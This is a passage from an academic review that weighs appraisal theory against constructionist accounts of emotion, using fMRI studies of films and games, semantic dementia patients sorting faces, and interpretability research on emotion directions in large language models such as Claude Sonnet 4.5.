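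Horikawa and colleagues also combined the two sets. Adding dimensions to the category model increased the number of voxels it could reliably predict by 1.8 per cent, while adding categories to the dimension model increased it by 75.9 per cent. This resembles a variance partition in which the dimensions explain almost no unique variance. The comparison is rough because it counts voxels that pass a threshold and would miss a small improvement in a voxel that had already passed.

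The larger number of categories explains only part of their advantage. In a separate test, the researchers decoded ratings from brain activity and used them to tell which of two videos a person had watched. They were right 81.9 per cent of the time with all 34 categories and 68.7 per cent with the 14 dimensions. With 14 categories chosen at random, they were still right 75.4 per cent of the time.

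These results count against any theory on which pleasantness and arousal carry most of the information. They are also a problem for appraisal theory. The dimensions included scales such as certainty and dominance, and Horikawa and colleagues describe them as a fuller set of appraisal dimensions than earlier comparisons had used. If appraisals drive the brain's response, we would expect activity in at least a few regions to match the appraisal ratings more closely than the emotion labels. In defence of appraisal theory, 14 scales may be too few. The researchers acknowledge that a set of appraisals detailed enough to distinguish dozens of emotions would carry the same information as their categories.

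The emotion categories may also have predicted brain activity better than the dimensions partly because they describe what is on the screen. "Sexual desire" and "aesthetic appreciation" narrow down the content of a video far more than "unpleasant" or "certain" does. To separate emotion from content, Horikawa and colleagues built two more models, one from the output of a neural network trained to recognize objects and one from people's descriptions of the scene, such as "cats" or "indoor". Emotion categories predicted activity better than either model in several frontal, parietal and temporal areas, many of them in the default network, so in those areas the categories capture information that a description of the content misses. The advantage of categories over dimensions would be more convincing if it remained after adding the content descriptions to both the category and dimension models.

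The videos may have favoured labels over appraisals. The researchers could decode ratings of every category except envy, contempt and guilt, and they suggest that too few videos evoked these three. A short silent clip can hardly show who broke a promise or who deserves the blame, so appraisals of agency and norms have little chance to influence brain activity.

Horikawa and colleagues also grouped the brain responses into 27 clusters without using the labels. Videos that scored high on disgust or sexual desire fell mostly into a few clusters, while those that scored high on a dimension such as arousal were spread over many. This seems to conflict with Azari's analyses, in which clusters mixed different emotions. But the researchers used only voxels that their category or dimension models predicted well. The category model had predicted better almost everywhere, so this selection probably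 favoured categories. Some related categories, such as fear and horror, still overlapped.

### Films rated by the people in the scanner

Both studies used ratings from people outside the scanner. In *Brain networks subserving functional core processes of emotions identified with componential modeling*, Mohammadi, Van De Ville and Vuilleumier (2023) used ratings from the participants themselves. Twenty people watched 40 film clips over four sessions. After each session, they watched the clips again and rated how they had felt the first time during selected short events, of which there were 119 across all sessions. The 32 rating items covered appraisals, urges, expressions, bodily sensations and feelings. The researchers added heart rate and breathing rate to these ratings.

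Mohammadi and colleagues used partial least squares correlation, which finds the combination of ratings and the combination of voxels that vary together most closely. It then finds a second pair that is unrelated to the first, and so on. They identified six reliable pairs and interpreted them as follows.

| Interpretation | Share of the covariance between ratings and brain activity |
|---|---|
| Value | 19.0% |
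| Novelty | 11.0% |
| Pleasurable experience | 6.0% |
| Monitoring of goals | 5.1% |
| Caring for others | 4.6% |
| Approach or avoidance | 3.4% |

These percentages are shares of what the ratings and brain activity have in common, so they do not show how much brain activity the ratings explain. The interpretations are uncertain. For example, the researchers call the last pair "avoidance" in one place and "approach tendency/curiosity" in another, because it combines violated norms and an urge to attack with some pleasant feeling.

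When Mohammadi and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the six items about feelings, they found two pairs, which resembled pleasantness and arousal and accounted for less of the covariance. They conclude, probably rightly, that the other items add information. But 34 measures have more opportunities to vary with brain activity than six do, so a test on new events would be fairer. Participants also chose emotion words for each event, but the researchers related these words to the six pairs only afterwards. The study therefore can't show whether appraisals predict brain activity better than labels do.

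Pleasantness appeared in two of the pairs, which bears on the dispute between appraisal and construction. In the first pair, it was associated with wanting the situation to continue and with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and amygdala. In the third, it was associated with intense feeling, facial movement and activity in sensory and motor areas. Sander and colleagues had argued that there are several kinds of pleasantness appraisal with different brain mechanisms, whereas under the notion of core affect, pleasantness is one thing. The result fits their view slightly better, but it is weak evidence because the method requires each new pair to be unrelated to the earlier ones, which can split a single process in two, and because constructionists no longer expect pleasantness to have one fixed pattern in the brain.

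Mohammadi and colleagues classified only nine of the 32 items as appraisals, and none covered whether the viewer could do anything about the event. They had chosen items that suit watching a film, and viewers cannot change what happens in a film. They state that they did not set out to confirm Scherer's component process model (CPM) against its rivals, and they count their results as support for componential models "such as the CPM or constructionist framework".

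*Emo-FilM*, a dataset from 2025, contains what researchers would need to compare appraisals with labels directly. Thirty people watched 14 short films in a scanner, and 44 raters scored the films on 50 items, which included both discrete emotions and appraisals. *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies* (2026) used the recordings for a different question, how similarly viewers' brains respond. It describes the films as complete stories with dialogue, about 11 minutes long on average, so viewers can learn who caused what and whether it was fair. To partition the variance, researchers could fit their models to 13 films and test them on the fourteenth. Testing on other moments of the same film would exaggerate the models' accuracy, because neighbouring moments share characters, music and mood.

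The average agreement between the raters in *Emo-FilM* was 0.38. Some of the disagreement is error, but some may reflect real differences in how people appraised the same event, and averaging the ratings discards those differences. If appraisals matter, your own ratings should predict your brain activity better than other people's ratings do. Researchers could test this by collecting appraisals from the people they scan.

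Researchers would also have to decide whether to remove the effects of heartbeat and breathing, which alter the fMRI signal by changing blood flow. They often remove these effects as noise, but *Probing neurodynamics of experienced emotions* (2023), a guide to film studies, points out that these signals may also be part of the emotion. Removing them could be unfair to both theories, because both give the body a central place in emotion.

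### What an appraisal rating measures

Skerry and Saxe say they studied how people work out what others feel, so their participants read about Caitlin losing her luggage rather than losing luggage themselves. They think people's everyday theory of emotion is probably fairly accurate, in which case it would resemble the correct scientific theory. But people could think about emotions in terms of blame and blocked goals even if emotions arose in some other way. Barrett cites the study in *Default mode network and emotion concepts*, an online note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, as one piece of evidence that the default network represents emotion concepts. She adds that this network shows similar patterns when people experience emotions and when they perceive them in others. If she is right, we can learn something about how people experience their own emotions by studying how they perceive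 other people's, but the link between the two is the conceptual knowledge that her theory emphasizes.

With films, it is harder to tell whose emotion a rating describes. *Naturalistic Stimuli in Affective Neuroimaging* recommends separating the emotion a film portrays from the one the viewer feels. A character may be calm while viewers, who can see the man behind the door, are terrified. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that their results may combine the two, since several of the areas where emotion categories predicted activity best also help people think about other minds. Mohammadi and colleagues told participants to report their own feelings, but participants were still watching events that happened to someone else.

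Raters may also use emotion concepts to answer questions about appraisal. A volunteer who reads that Naomi's boss has asked her to close the door may think "she must be scared" and therefore rate her control as low. The rating would then contain the emotion label in another form. Skerry and Saxe reduced this risk by giving the appraisal questions and the emotion questions to different volunteers, but volunteers can think of fear without seeing the word. The risk is greater in Mohammadi and colleagues' film study, whose participants chose emotion words and answered the other items about the same event. Researchers could rely less on impressions by recording facts of the plot, such as whether another person caused the loss and whether the character had a way to prevent it.

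Even if the appraisal ratings were perfect, a constructionist could still explain why they predict brain activity. Lindquist and colleagues treat appraisals as products of conceptualization, so they would expect appraisal ratings to predict activity in the regions they assign to conceptualization, which is roughly what Skerry and Saxe found. They could therefore claim both the 4 per cent and the 8 per cent in the invented example for their theory.

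These comparisons are riskier for causal appraisal theorists, because if a full set of appraisals explained nothing extra, appraisals could hardly be driving the response. The study by Horikawa and colleagues came closest to that result, but it used only 14 scales, and its videos showed very little that viewers could control or blame on anyone.

### Giving people power over a monster

Manipulating an appraisal provides stronger evidence that it causes brain activity than asking people to rate it does. If people who rate their control as low also show more activity in the insula, lacking control may have caused the activity. But the activity may instead have been part of a panic that led them to rate their control as low, or something else, such as the speed of an approaching threat, may have caused both. If the experimenter decides who has control before the threat appears, the panic can't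 have caused the lack of control. If the conditions are otherwise the same, no other difference, such as the threat's speed, can explain the activity either.

In *Computational imaging during video game playing shows dynamic synchronization*, Leitão, Meuleman and colleagues (2020) manipulated two of Scherer's variables in an arcade game. Twenty-six people steered a figure through a maze, collecting coins while a monster moved around. Touching the monster earned points if it was good and lost points if it was bad, which varied goal conduciveness. In half of the levels, players could activate a "super-power" that improved the result of touching either kind of monster, which varied coping potential. The table shows the points for each touch, assuming that players activated the power when they had it.

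| Monster | Without power | With power |
|---|---|---|
| Good | +10 | +100 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | −100 | −10 |

*Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies* (2026) notes that most imaging studies of emotion have recorded people's reactions while they watched something. Here the players had something to lose and could act, approaching good monsters and running from bad ones. When they looked at screenshots afterwards, they reported more satisfaction with good monsters and more anxiety and frustration with bad ones. They also recognized that the power let them change the outcome.

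Having the power increased activity in areas for planning and controlling movement, while lacking it increased activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and insula. Good monsters produced more activity in the amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and bad ones in the anterior insula, anterior cingulate and thalamus. Leitão and colleagues emphasize most that the effect of power depended on the type of monster. They found this interaction in the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate, the right amygdala and the periaqueductal grey, among other areas, and interpret it as support for Scherer's idea that combinations of appraisals produce different emotions.

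The number of points at stake may explain the result more simply. A touch gained or lost 100 points when players without power met a bad monster or players with power met a good one. In the other two combinations, it was worth 10. The test for an interaction compares these two pairs, so a region that responded only to the number of points at stake would show an interaction even if it did not register power. An appraisal theorist could call this response relevance detection and a constructionist could call it salience, so it would not help decide between the theories.

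Good and bad monsters also differed in ways other than their effect on the player's goal. Bad monsters moved faster than the player and chased constantly, whereas good ones moved at the player's speed and sometimes wandered off. Leitão and colleagues acknowledge that their design may not separate goal conduciveness from reward. They compared conditions that offered different rewards but involved the same type of monster, and did not find the pattern that distinguished good monsters from bad. Reward alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between monsters, but this comparison does not resolve the problem with the interaction.

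The same experiment tested another part of Scherer's theory, that an emotional episode occurs when appraisal, motivation, expression and bodily reaction become synchronized. The researchers estimated synchronization once by comparing the activity of the four brain networks over time, and once by entering players' behaviour, facial muscle activity and bodily responses into a computer model. Both estimates pointed to the basal ganglia, the posterior insula and areas along the brain's midline, which is impressive because they used different data. But players reported their feelings only afterwards and for each type of level, so nobody knows whether they felt more emotion at the synchronized moments. Leitão and colleagues also acknowledge that fMRI is too slow to show which component drives the others.

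A revised game could vary players' power separately from their points. In some levels, players would have a button that disables the monster for a few seconds. In others, the button would do nothing, and the game would disable the monster at the moments when another player had used the button. Points and time in danger would then be the same on average, whether or not players had power. Players would rate their emotions after each level, and the researchers would enter these ratings and the power they had assigned into an encoding model. If assigned power explained brain activity that the emotion ratings did not, that result could not come from raters inferring a lack of control from fear.

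## What happens when emotion words and concepts are added or lost

Researchers can't easily keep emotion concepts out of an experiment on appraisal, because healthy adults always have them. But brain disease can destroy these concepts, and constructionists and appraisal theorists disagree about what should then happen to a person's emotions.

Appraisal theorists can accept much of Barrett and Lindquist's model, but not the role it gives to concepts. Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack (2015), in *The role of language in emotion*, call language "constitutive of both emotion experiences and perceptions". If so, someone who has lost the concepts of anger and fear should feel only good or bad, calm or worked up. Scherer and Moors treat labelling as optional, so in their view the same person could still be angry without being able to say so.

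Sauter (2018), in *Is there a role for language in emotion perception?*, separates the strong claim that language or concepts are necessary for perceiving distinct emotions from the weaker claim that words have some influence on emotion. The weaker claim is much less controversial, and only the strong one is a serious test of the two theories.

### Three patients sort photographs

Semantic dementia gradually destroys a person's knowledge of what words and things mean, while their speech stays fluent. According to the review *Frontotemporal Dementias*, patients also fail non-verbal tests of meaning, which suggests that they lose concepts as well as words.

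In *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss*, Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues (2014) studied three such patients, known as EG, FZ and CP. Their brains had shrunk mainly at the tip of the left temporal lobe, and they scored normally on tests of reasoning and vision. The researchers gave them photographs of people scowling, pouting, smiling, wrinkling their noses, widening their eyes or looking neutral, and asked them to sort the photographs into as many piles as they found meaningful. Forty-four healthy older people did the same.

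The healthy group made 7.8 piles on average, and all but two people made at least six. EG made three piles and called them "happy", "nothing" and "rough". FZ made four, one of which he called "sad", "mad" and "questioning" at different times. CP began with three, then split the negative one after the researchers told her she could check her work. She called the halves "not up" and "really not up at all". All three patients mixed up negative expressions with each other but rarely confused positive with negative ones.

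The researchers then gave FZ and CP more help, first by asking for six numbered piles, then by starting each pile with an example photograph, and finally by labelling the piles with emotion words. The table shows the share of all sorted faces that were negative and were put in a pile made up mostly of a different negative expression.

| Task | FZ | CP |
|---|---|---|
| Free sorting | 44% | 36% |
| Six numbers | 33% | 34% |
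| Six example faces | 19% | 17% |
| Six emotion words | 28% | 31% |

Emotion words usually help healthy adults with such tasks, but they helped these patients less than example faces did. When CP asked, "What is anger?", the researchers explained that it is what you feel when someone does something bad to you. Neither patient could use such explanations to sort the faces. Both sorted the photographs perfectly by person, so they could follow instructions and tell faces apart. EG, who did fewer of the tasks, matched every expression to the examples correctly.

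### How much the errors reveal

Sauter objects that the patients may have made more errors in the free sort simply because they made fewer piles, and the arithmetic supports her. Four of the six expressions were negative, so somebody who recognized every expression but used only two piles for the negative ones would still have an error rate of at least 33 per cent, and CP's rate was 36 per cent. With a single negative pile the rate would be 50 per cent, and EG's was 47 per cent. The error rates therefore provide little evidence beyond the number of piles. Sauter also notes that only two of the three patients had error rates significantly different from the healthy group's 22 per cent.

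The numbers of piles are hard to compare because FZ and CP sorted 36 photographs, while EG and the healthy group sorted 120. People may make more piles when they have more to sort. Sauter also points out that the healthy group didn't produce the expected six piles, and recommends repeating the study with better-tested photographs.

The later tasks are stronger evidence, because they largely removed the difference in the number of piles. CP used all six numbered piles, four of them for negative faces, and still had an error rate of 34 per cent, close to the 38 per cent or so expected from dealing the negative faces at random into four equal piles. But the healthy group did only the free sort, so there is no healthy comparison for the tasks with numbers or words. The patients also made errors when matching faces to example faces. Matching a scowl to another scowl requires no knowledge of anger,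 but FZ put 19 per cent of the faces in the wrong pile and CP 22 per cent. Some of their errors in the other tasks may therefore have had nothing to do with emotion concepts.

Larger studies confirm that patients with semantic dementia have trouble recognizing emotions, but so do patients with other forms of frontotemporal dementia. *Discrete Neural Correlates for the Recognition of Negative Emotions* compares patients with three forms of the disease. Those with semantic dementia recognized 60 per cent of angry faces, compared with 58 per cent for patients whose disease mainly affects behaviour, 56 per cent for patients who mainly have trouble producing speech, and 83 per cent for healthy people. The three patient groups did not differ significantly on any emotion. Guessing among six emotions would produce a score far below 60 per cent, so many patients with semantic dementia probably keep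 part of the concept of anger.

Miller, Hsieh and colleagues (2011) found in *One Size Does Not Fit All* that semantic dementia, the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease impaired emotion recognition about equally, but through distinct cognitive deficits. In *A tale of two hemispheres*, ten patients with mainly right-sided semantic dementia had more difficulty recognizing anger than 12 with mainly left-sided damage, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in semantic knowledge and face processing. Loss of concepts may therefore explain only part of the problem in right-sided patients. The three patients who sorted photographs had mainly left-sided damage, so they provide a better test of how losing concepts affects emotion perception.

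Strokes provide another test, because they can damage the ability to retrieve knowledge while leaving much of the knowledge intact. In *Impaired emotion perception and categorization in semantic aphasia*, Souter, Lindquist and Jefferies (2021) found that patients with this problem also had difficulty perceiving and categorizing emotion. The earlier result is therefore less likely to have been peculiar to three people or one disease, although Lindquist took part in both studies.

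### Is it the word, the concept or the grouping?

Patients who sort faces badly may have lost emotion concepts in particular or the ability to group things in general. *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming of secondary but not primary colours* (Rogers, Graham and Patterson, 2015) reports a similar problem with colours. Patients with semantic dementia could distinguish very similar colours but had trouble grouping colours into categories, so failing a sorting task doesn't necessarily mean that a person can't see the differences between the items. The patients' perception and memory were also normal for red, green and blue but impaired for the colours in between, which supports the constructionist idea that knowledge shapes perception.

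An earlier patient, LEW, who had difficulty finding words after a stroke, showed a similar pattern with faces. He sorted emotional faces unusually, and differently on different occasions, but did about as well as healthy people at picking the odd one out of several faces or judging whether two were the same. The researchers who tested him concluded that people can judge similarity without language but need more than similarity to form categories. Lindquist and colleagues consider LEW a weaker test than their own patients because he had trouble retrieving words but still had the concepts.

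Sauter and her colleagues studied healthy speakers of Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico that has no separate words for anger and disgust. They tested whether these speakers still perceive a boundary between angry and disgusted faces. If so, they should find it easier to tell apart two faces on opposite sides of the boundary than two equally different faces on the same side. The speakers did find this easier, and the effect was as large as in speakers of a language that has both words.

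This result is a problem for the claim that people need emotion words to perceive emotions as distinct, but less so for the claim that they need concepts. People can have a concept without a word for it, as Sauter says of English speakers who are delighted to discover "schadenfreude". A constructionist could therefore say that Maya speakers have separate concepts of anger and disgust. But in Lindquist and colleagues' 2012 account of the model, the word holds a category's varied instances together, so a constructionist who says words aren't necessary has to explain what else does this.

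Other experiments make a word temporarily less accessible. After people repeat "anger" aloud 30 times, the word loses some of its meaning for them, and they become slower and less accurate at judging whether two scowling faces match. This suggests that words affect perception even when the task doesn't require naming anything. But Gendron and Lindquist (2012) acknowledge that people still do better than chance in many experiments that remove emotion words from the task. They reply that language could still be operating implicitly. That is possible, but one could say the same about almost any result in healthy people, because they never lose the concept altogether.

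### Perceiving anger and being angry

The patients sorted other people's faces but were not made to feel angry or afraid themselves. Constructionists acknowledged at the time that no one had yet done the corresponding research on felt emotion. Their theory treats perceiving and experiencing emotion as similar processes, so it predicts that a failure in one will accompany a failure in the other. Appraisal theorists have no reason to predict this, because recognizing anger in a stranger's scowl requires knowing what scowls usually mean, whereas becoming angry requires only evaluating something that is happening to you.

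Lindquist and colleagues say they did not design the sorting study to test appraisal models, which in their view make no predictions about language in emotion perception. It was again aimed mainly at basic emotion theory. None of the patients described the faces in terms of appraisals or urges, such as by saying someone looked uncertain or about to run away. The researchers allow that patients might have been able to sort the faces this way if asked. They also suggest that knowledge of appraisals may be part of the emotion concepts that the disease destroys.

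The patients' behaviour slightly favours the appraisal side. The researchers chose patients who, according to clinical assessments, still behaved appropriately and approached and avoided things normally. CP no longer knew what "anger" meant, but she evidently still responded to good and bad events in an organized way. A constructionist can attribute this to core affect, which guides approach and avoidance without any concept of emotion. The assessments would count strongly against that explanation only if they showed more, for example that she confronted people who wronged her and fled from threats she couldn't control.

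Adding a concept is easier than removing one. In a 2008 experiment on felt emotion, Lindquist and Barrett made knowledge about fear more accessible to some participants and put them in an unpleasant mood. These participants were more likely to see the world as full of risk than those with anger in mind and an unpleasant mood, those with only an unpleasant mood, or those with fear in mind and a neutral mood. The effect therefore needed both the mood and the concept, as the constructionist model predicts. But thinking about fear also means thinking about danger and helplessness, so the experiment may have changed how participants appraised their situation, which a causal appraisal theorist would expect to make them more fearful. The result is good evidence that concepts can shape an emotion, but hardly any evidence that emotions require concepts.

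### Emotion words in the scanner

In 2017, researchers in Lindquist's laboratory pooled 386 imaging studies with 7,333 participants and compared tasks that contained emotion words, such as "anger", with tasks that did not. Studies more often reported activity in regions that process meaning when emotion words were present, and in the amygdala and neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus when they were absent. General words such as "pleasant" did not have the same effect.

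The first finding is unsurprising, since reading any word involves processing its meaning. The second fits the constructionist idea that the amygdala responds to uncertainty and that an emotion word reduces that uncertainty. But the researchers acknowledge that it would also fit if naming an emotion weakens a response that has already begun. *Faces in Context*, a review, describes evidence that labelling negative faces reduces amygdala activity and suggests that this may be a form of emotion regulation. Appraisal theorists can readily accept this explanation, because a response must exist before a person can regulate it.

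Differences between the tasks could also have contributed. When experimenters show emotion words, they usually ask participants to choose between them. Without the words, they often ask participants just to look at the pictures. People who are busy choosing may pay less attention to what is frightening in a picture. The participants in both kinds of study also had normal emotion concepts, so the meta-analysis compared prompting a concept with leaving it unprompted, which is very different from comparing people who have a concept with people who don't.

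Satpute, Nook and colleagues (2016), in *Emotions in “Black and White” or Shades of Gray?*, had participants make the same judgements in two ways, sometimes by choosing between two categories, such as calm and fear, and sometimes by using a continuous scale. The response format affected the threshold at which people perceived an emotion. For example, someone who rates a slightly tense face as 40 per cent fearful on the scale may call it "fear" when forced to choose, although 40 per cent is nearer to calm. Differences between people in the size of these shifts corresponded with activity in the amygdala and the front of the insula, and with how strongly these regions were coupled to the medial prefrontal cortex.

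Satpute and colleagues conclude that thinking in categories may actively shape how the brain represents emotion. This is a stronger result than the meta-analysis, because the same experiment included both kinds of judgement. But the brain activity could instead have caused the shifts. A person whose amygdala responds strongly to a slightly tense face may be more inclined to call it fearful when there are only two choices. fMRI is too slow to show whether the activity came before or after the decision. Participants also thought about emotion in both conditions, so the experiment can't show what happens without emotion concepts.

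Emotion words can produce widespread brain activity even when nothing emotional is happening. In *More than labels*, participants only judged whether emotion words were pleasant or unpleasant. Patterns of activity in limbic, prefrontal, midline and sensorimotor areas carried information about the words beyond their pleasantness and length. This fits the constructionist view that emotion concepts draw on the brain's systems for sensing, acting and feeling. This finding also makes it harder to decode emotions from those areas, because a decoder might detect that a person is thinking of the word "fear" rather than feeling afraid.

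Leshin, Carter and colleagues (2024) found that access to emotion words changed the coupling between brain regions differently in Chinese and White American participants (*Language access differentially alters functional connectivity during emotion perception across cultures*). Constructionists would expect this if the two cultures teach different concepts of anger. Like the sorting study, though, this study examined how people perceive emotions in other people's faces.

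### What each theory predicts without the concepts

A better test would measure emotion in a patient who has lost emotion concepts. Suppose the patient faces two mildly unpleasant events. In one, an experimenter keeps moving a cup the patient is reaching for, and the patient can push the experimenter's hand away. In the other, a machine blows puffs of air at the patient's face, and the patient can't stop it. The two events are equally unpleasant and arousing, but healthy people usually find the first annoying and the second a little frightening.

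| Measure | Causal appraisal theory | Barrett and Lindquist's model |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance (sweating, a sign of arousal) | rises in both events, because both matter to the patient | rises in both events, because core affect changes |
| Action tendency | an urge to push back in the first event and to withdraw in the second | avoidance of both, except where reflexes or learned habits differ |
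| Amygdala response | present in both events, because it detects relevance | present in both events, and perhaps prolonged because no concept reduces the uncertainty |

Skin conductance is the easiest of the three to record but the least useful here. The amygdala would not help much either, even if it were healthy, and frontotemporal dementia may damage it. According to Lindquist and colleagues, patients in the *Discrete Neural Correlates* study who had more trouble labelling fear tended to have lost more amygdala tissue.

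Action tendencies are more promising. If patients in several unfamiliar situations consistently pushed back when they could influence an event and withdrew when they couldn't, habit would be an unlikely explanation. But constructionists could still deny that the patients were angry or afraid. They accept that animals have core affect but deny that they have anger, even though animals attack and flee. The remaining disagreement would be about what the patients felt, and patients who don't understand "anger" can't report feeling it.

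Researchers could get around this by asking patients to judge similarity. They would show patients short films of three of their own recent episodes, all equally unpleasant, and ask which one had felt different from the other two. Patients with semantic dementia tend to remember recent events in their own lives, and LEW's results suggest that, without language, picking the odd one out is easier than sorting. Patients would have had the same degree of control in two of the episodes, but those two would look quite different, so patients couldn't succeed by comparing the scenes. If they chose by control, they would be distinguishing feelings for which they no longer had a category, which would be difficult for Barrett and Lindquist to explain.

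Random choices would count against appraisal theory only if patients could still evaluate the events. So the researchers would have to check that patients use control when they have it, for example that they reach for a switch that works and ignore one that doesn't. They should also test many patients with different degrees of loss. If constructionists are right, patients' ability to tell their own states apart should decline with their knowledge of emotion concepts, even among patients who know the same amount about animals and tools. If appraisal theorists are right, this ability should decline only when patients can no longer evaluate the events.

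Studies of healthy volunteers could check the findings from patients. Magnetic stimulation of the anterior temporal lobe can briefly slow people's access to meaning, and once the effect wears off, volunteers can describe how they felt. Researchers could apply it just before the cup moves or the air blows, then compare the urge to push or withdraw with the same person's response after stimulation of another region. Because stimulation only slows access to a concept, an unchanged response would not show that the concept is unnecessary. But if the urges to push and to withdraw became harder to tell apart while arousal and use of the switch stayed the same, the result would support constructionism with evidence about felt emotion, which sorting photographs can't provide.

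## What the internal states of artificial neural networks could show

Brain disease destroys emotion concepts along with much else, and magnetic stimulation only slows people's access to them. Researchers can intervene much more precisely in an artificial neural network, a program in which layers of simple units turn one set of numbers into another. During training, an algorithm adjusts the connections between units until the outputs match a large set of examples. Most recent work on emotion in these networks uses large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text.

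A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer adds its contribution to a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. Each layer also draws information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. When a model reaches the end of "Her brother sold her bicycle without asking, and she felt", the activations at "felt" must contain whatever the model uses to predict "furious" rather than "grateful".

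Researchers can read every number in a network's internal state exactly, whereas each voxel in a brain scan averages over many neurons. They can change a few of these numbers and run the same sentence again with everything else unchanged. They can also choose the text a network learns from, which they cannot do for a child. But *how emotions affect llms*, a comment from Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, says that although every component of a network can be inspected, the principles by which the components work together remain unclear.

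### Probes, steering and ablation

A probe is a decoder trained on a network's activations instead of brain scans. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the weighted sum of the activations measures how far the network's current state lies along that direction.

Suppose a tiny network has three activations, (2, 0, 1), and a probe for anger has the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), which define a direction. The anger signal is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0, or 1.2. Steering adds some amount of the direction to the activations, so adding five units gives (5, 4, 1) and raises the signal to 6.2. Ablation removes the direction from the activations. Here, that means subtracting 1.2 units, which gives (1.28, −0.96, 1) and a signal of zero, while anything at right angles to the direction stays the same. Real models work in the same way with thousands of activations.

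A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may never use it. Steering shows that changing the information can change the output, and ablation tests whether the output depends on it.

Almost any large change will disrupt a network, so researchers need to compare the effects of emotion directions with those of random ones. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) adds emotion directions at 1, 2.5 or 5 per cent of the size of the original activations, and does the same with 50 random directions. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) also uses random directions, to check the effects of a direction that runs from unpleasant to pleasant. To build that direction, the researchers removed ten patterns that vary among emotionally neutral passages, since those patterns can't be about emotion.

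Steering has some problems that random directions don't solve. According to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), emotional states lie along a curved surface, so steering in a straight line from anger to joy may pass through a region the model has never encountered. The model may behave oddly there for reasons unrelated to either emotion.

### Changing who is to blame

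*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2025) is the most direct work on appraisal. It used thousands of short descriptions by people who had recalled an event that made them feel one of 13 emotions (including a neutral state) and had rated it on appraisal variables. One person who recalled feeling fear wrote "A housemate came at me with a knife" and gave the event the lowest rating for pleasantness and the highest for another person's agency.

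Ten language models, with between 1 and 14 billion adjustable connections, had to name the emotion in each description. They matched the writer's own label at least about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for human readers and about 7 per cent by chance. Tak and colleagues then analysed only the descriptions that a model had labelled correctly. This is reasonable for studying how a model succeeds, but it leaves out the cases in which the model's links between events and emotions fail, and probably makes those links look tidier than they are.

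Tak and colleagues looked for where a model determines an emotion by copying activations from one description into the processing of another. If the model is processing a description of a birthday, receives activations from a story about a funeral and then outputs "sadness", the copied activations contained the information about the emotion. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, copying the output of the attention mechanism had this effect mainly in layers 9 to 11 of 16. When the task was to name the first word of a description, the last layers mattered most, so the middle layers were not the most important for every task.

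The researchers also trained a probe for each appraisal and steered the same model with the resulting directions at layer 9. The model answered "anger" more often when they increased other-agency, the sense that somebody else caused the event, and "guilt" more often when they reduced it. Increasing pleasantness produced more joy and pride. Doing so while reducing other-agency produced pride but eliminated joy, as an appraisal theorist would predict for a good event of one's own making. These results can't be explained by steering simply disrupting the model, because opposite changes had opposite and sensible effects.

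These results show that a model's emotion labels respond to appraisal directions, but they don't show that the model normally computes appraisals before emotions. Appraisal probes and emotion probes both stopped improving at about layer 10. If the model derived anger from blame, you might expect blame to become readable in an earlier layer than anger. Appraisal and emotion directions also matched most closely in the early layers, where the appraisal probes performed worst. Both kinds of probe may have relied there on something crude, such as how negative the words were.

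The steering has a related weakness. Before adding an appraisal direction, Tak and colleagues removed whatever it shared with the other appraisals, but not what it shared with the emotions. At layer 9 the directions for other-agency and anger still overlapped, so adding the other-agency direction also added some of the anger direction, which may partly explain why the answer changed. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals may only correlate with the emotions, or that the emotions may influence the appraisals instead.

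Larger models also differ in how far their emotion labels depend on appraisal. *CAREBench* (2026) changed the appraisals in the input and compared how models' and people's emotion ratings changed in response. The models' responses matched people's most closely when relevance or goal congruence changed. But two models that predicted negative emotions reasonably well responded much more weakly to such changes than the Claude, GPT and Qwen models did. A network can therefore name emotions fairly well without relying much on appraisals, perhaps because certain events and emotion words often appear together in text.

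*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that language models detected almost perfectly whether a situation was emotional in text without emotional keywords, and that this ability was separable from the ability to identify which emotion was involved. The article compares this to appraisal theory, in which a quick check of significance precedes a finer evaluation. A constructionist could equally describe it as core affect followed by conceptualization, and neither interpretation predicts anything that the other rules out. The article also acknowledges that some of its statistical tests had too little data.

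### Emotion concepts in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of emotion directions. In it, researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. To get one direction for each word, they averaged the activations over all the stories for that emotion, subtracted the average for all emotions, and removed patterns that also occurred in neutral text.

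The directions responded to meaning as well as vocabulary. In one test, a user writes that they feel great after taking a painkiller and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" signal rose in the later layers, although no word in the message expressed fear.

The 171 emotions differed most along a direction that accounted for 26 per cent of the variation and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness. The second direction accounted for 15 per cent and correlated at 0.66 with their ratings of arousal. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), which extends this work to open-source models, cites an earlier finding that a single direction can capture how positive or negative a text is across different tasks. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) found a low-dimensional space of emotions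 that carried over to eight datasets in five languages.

These dimensions may reflect how people use emotion words rather than core affect. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find them surprising and expected much simpler programs to reveal the same structure, because people use emotion words in ways that reflect pleasantness and arousal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) fitted the two axes to a model's own ratings of 27 emotion words, then found that directions taken from text passages formed a circle around those axes, like the circle psychologists have found in people's judgements. The method may have contributed to this result, because it looks for a circle where the model's use of emotion words makes one most likely, although it does not guarantee one.

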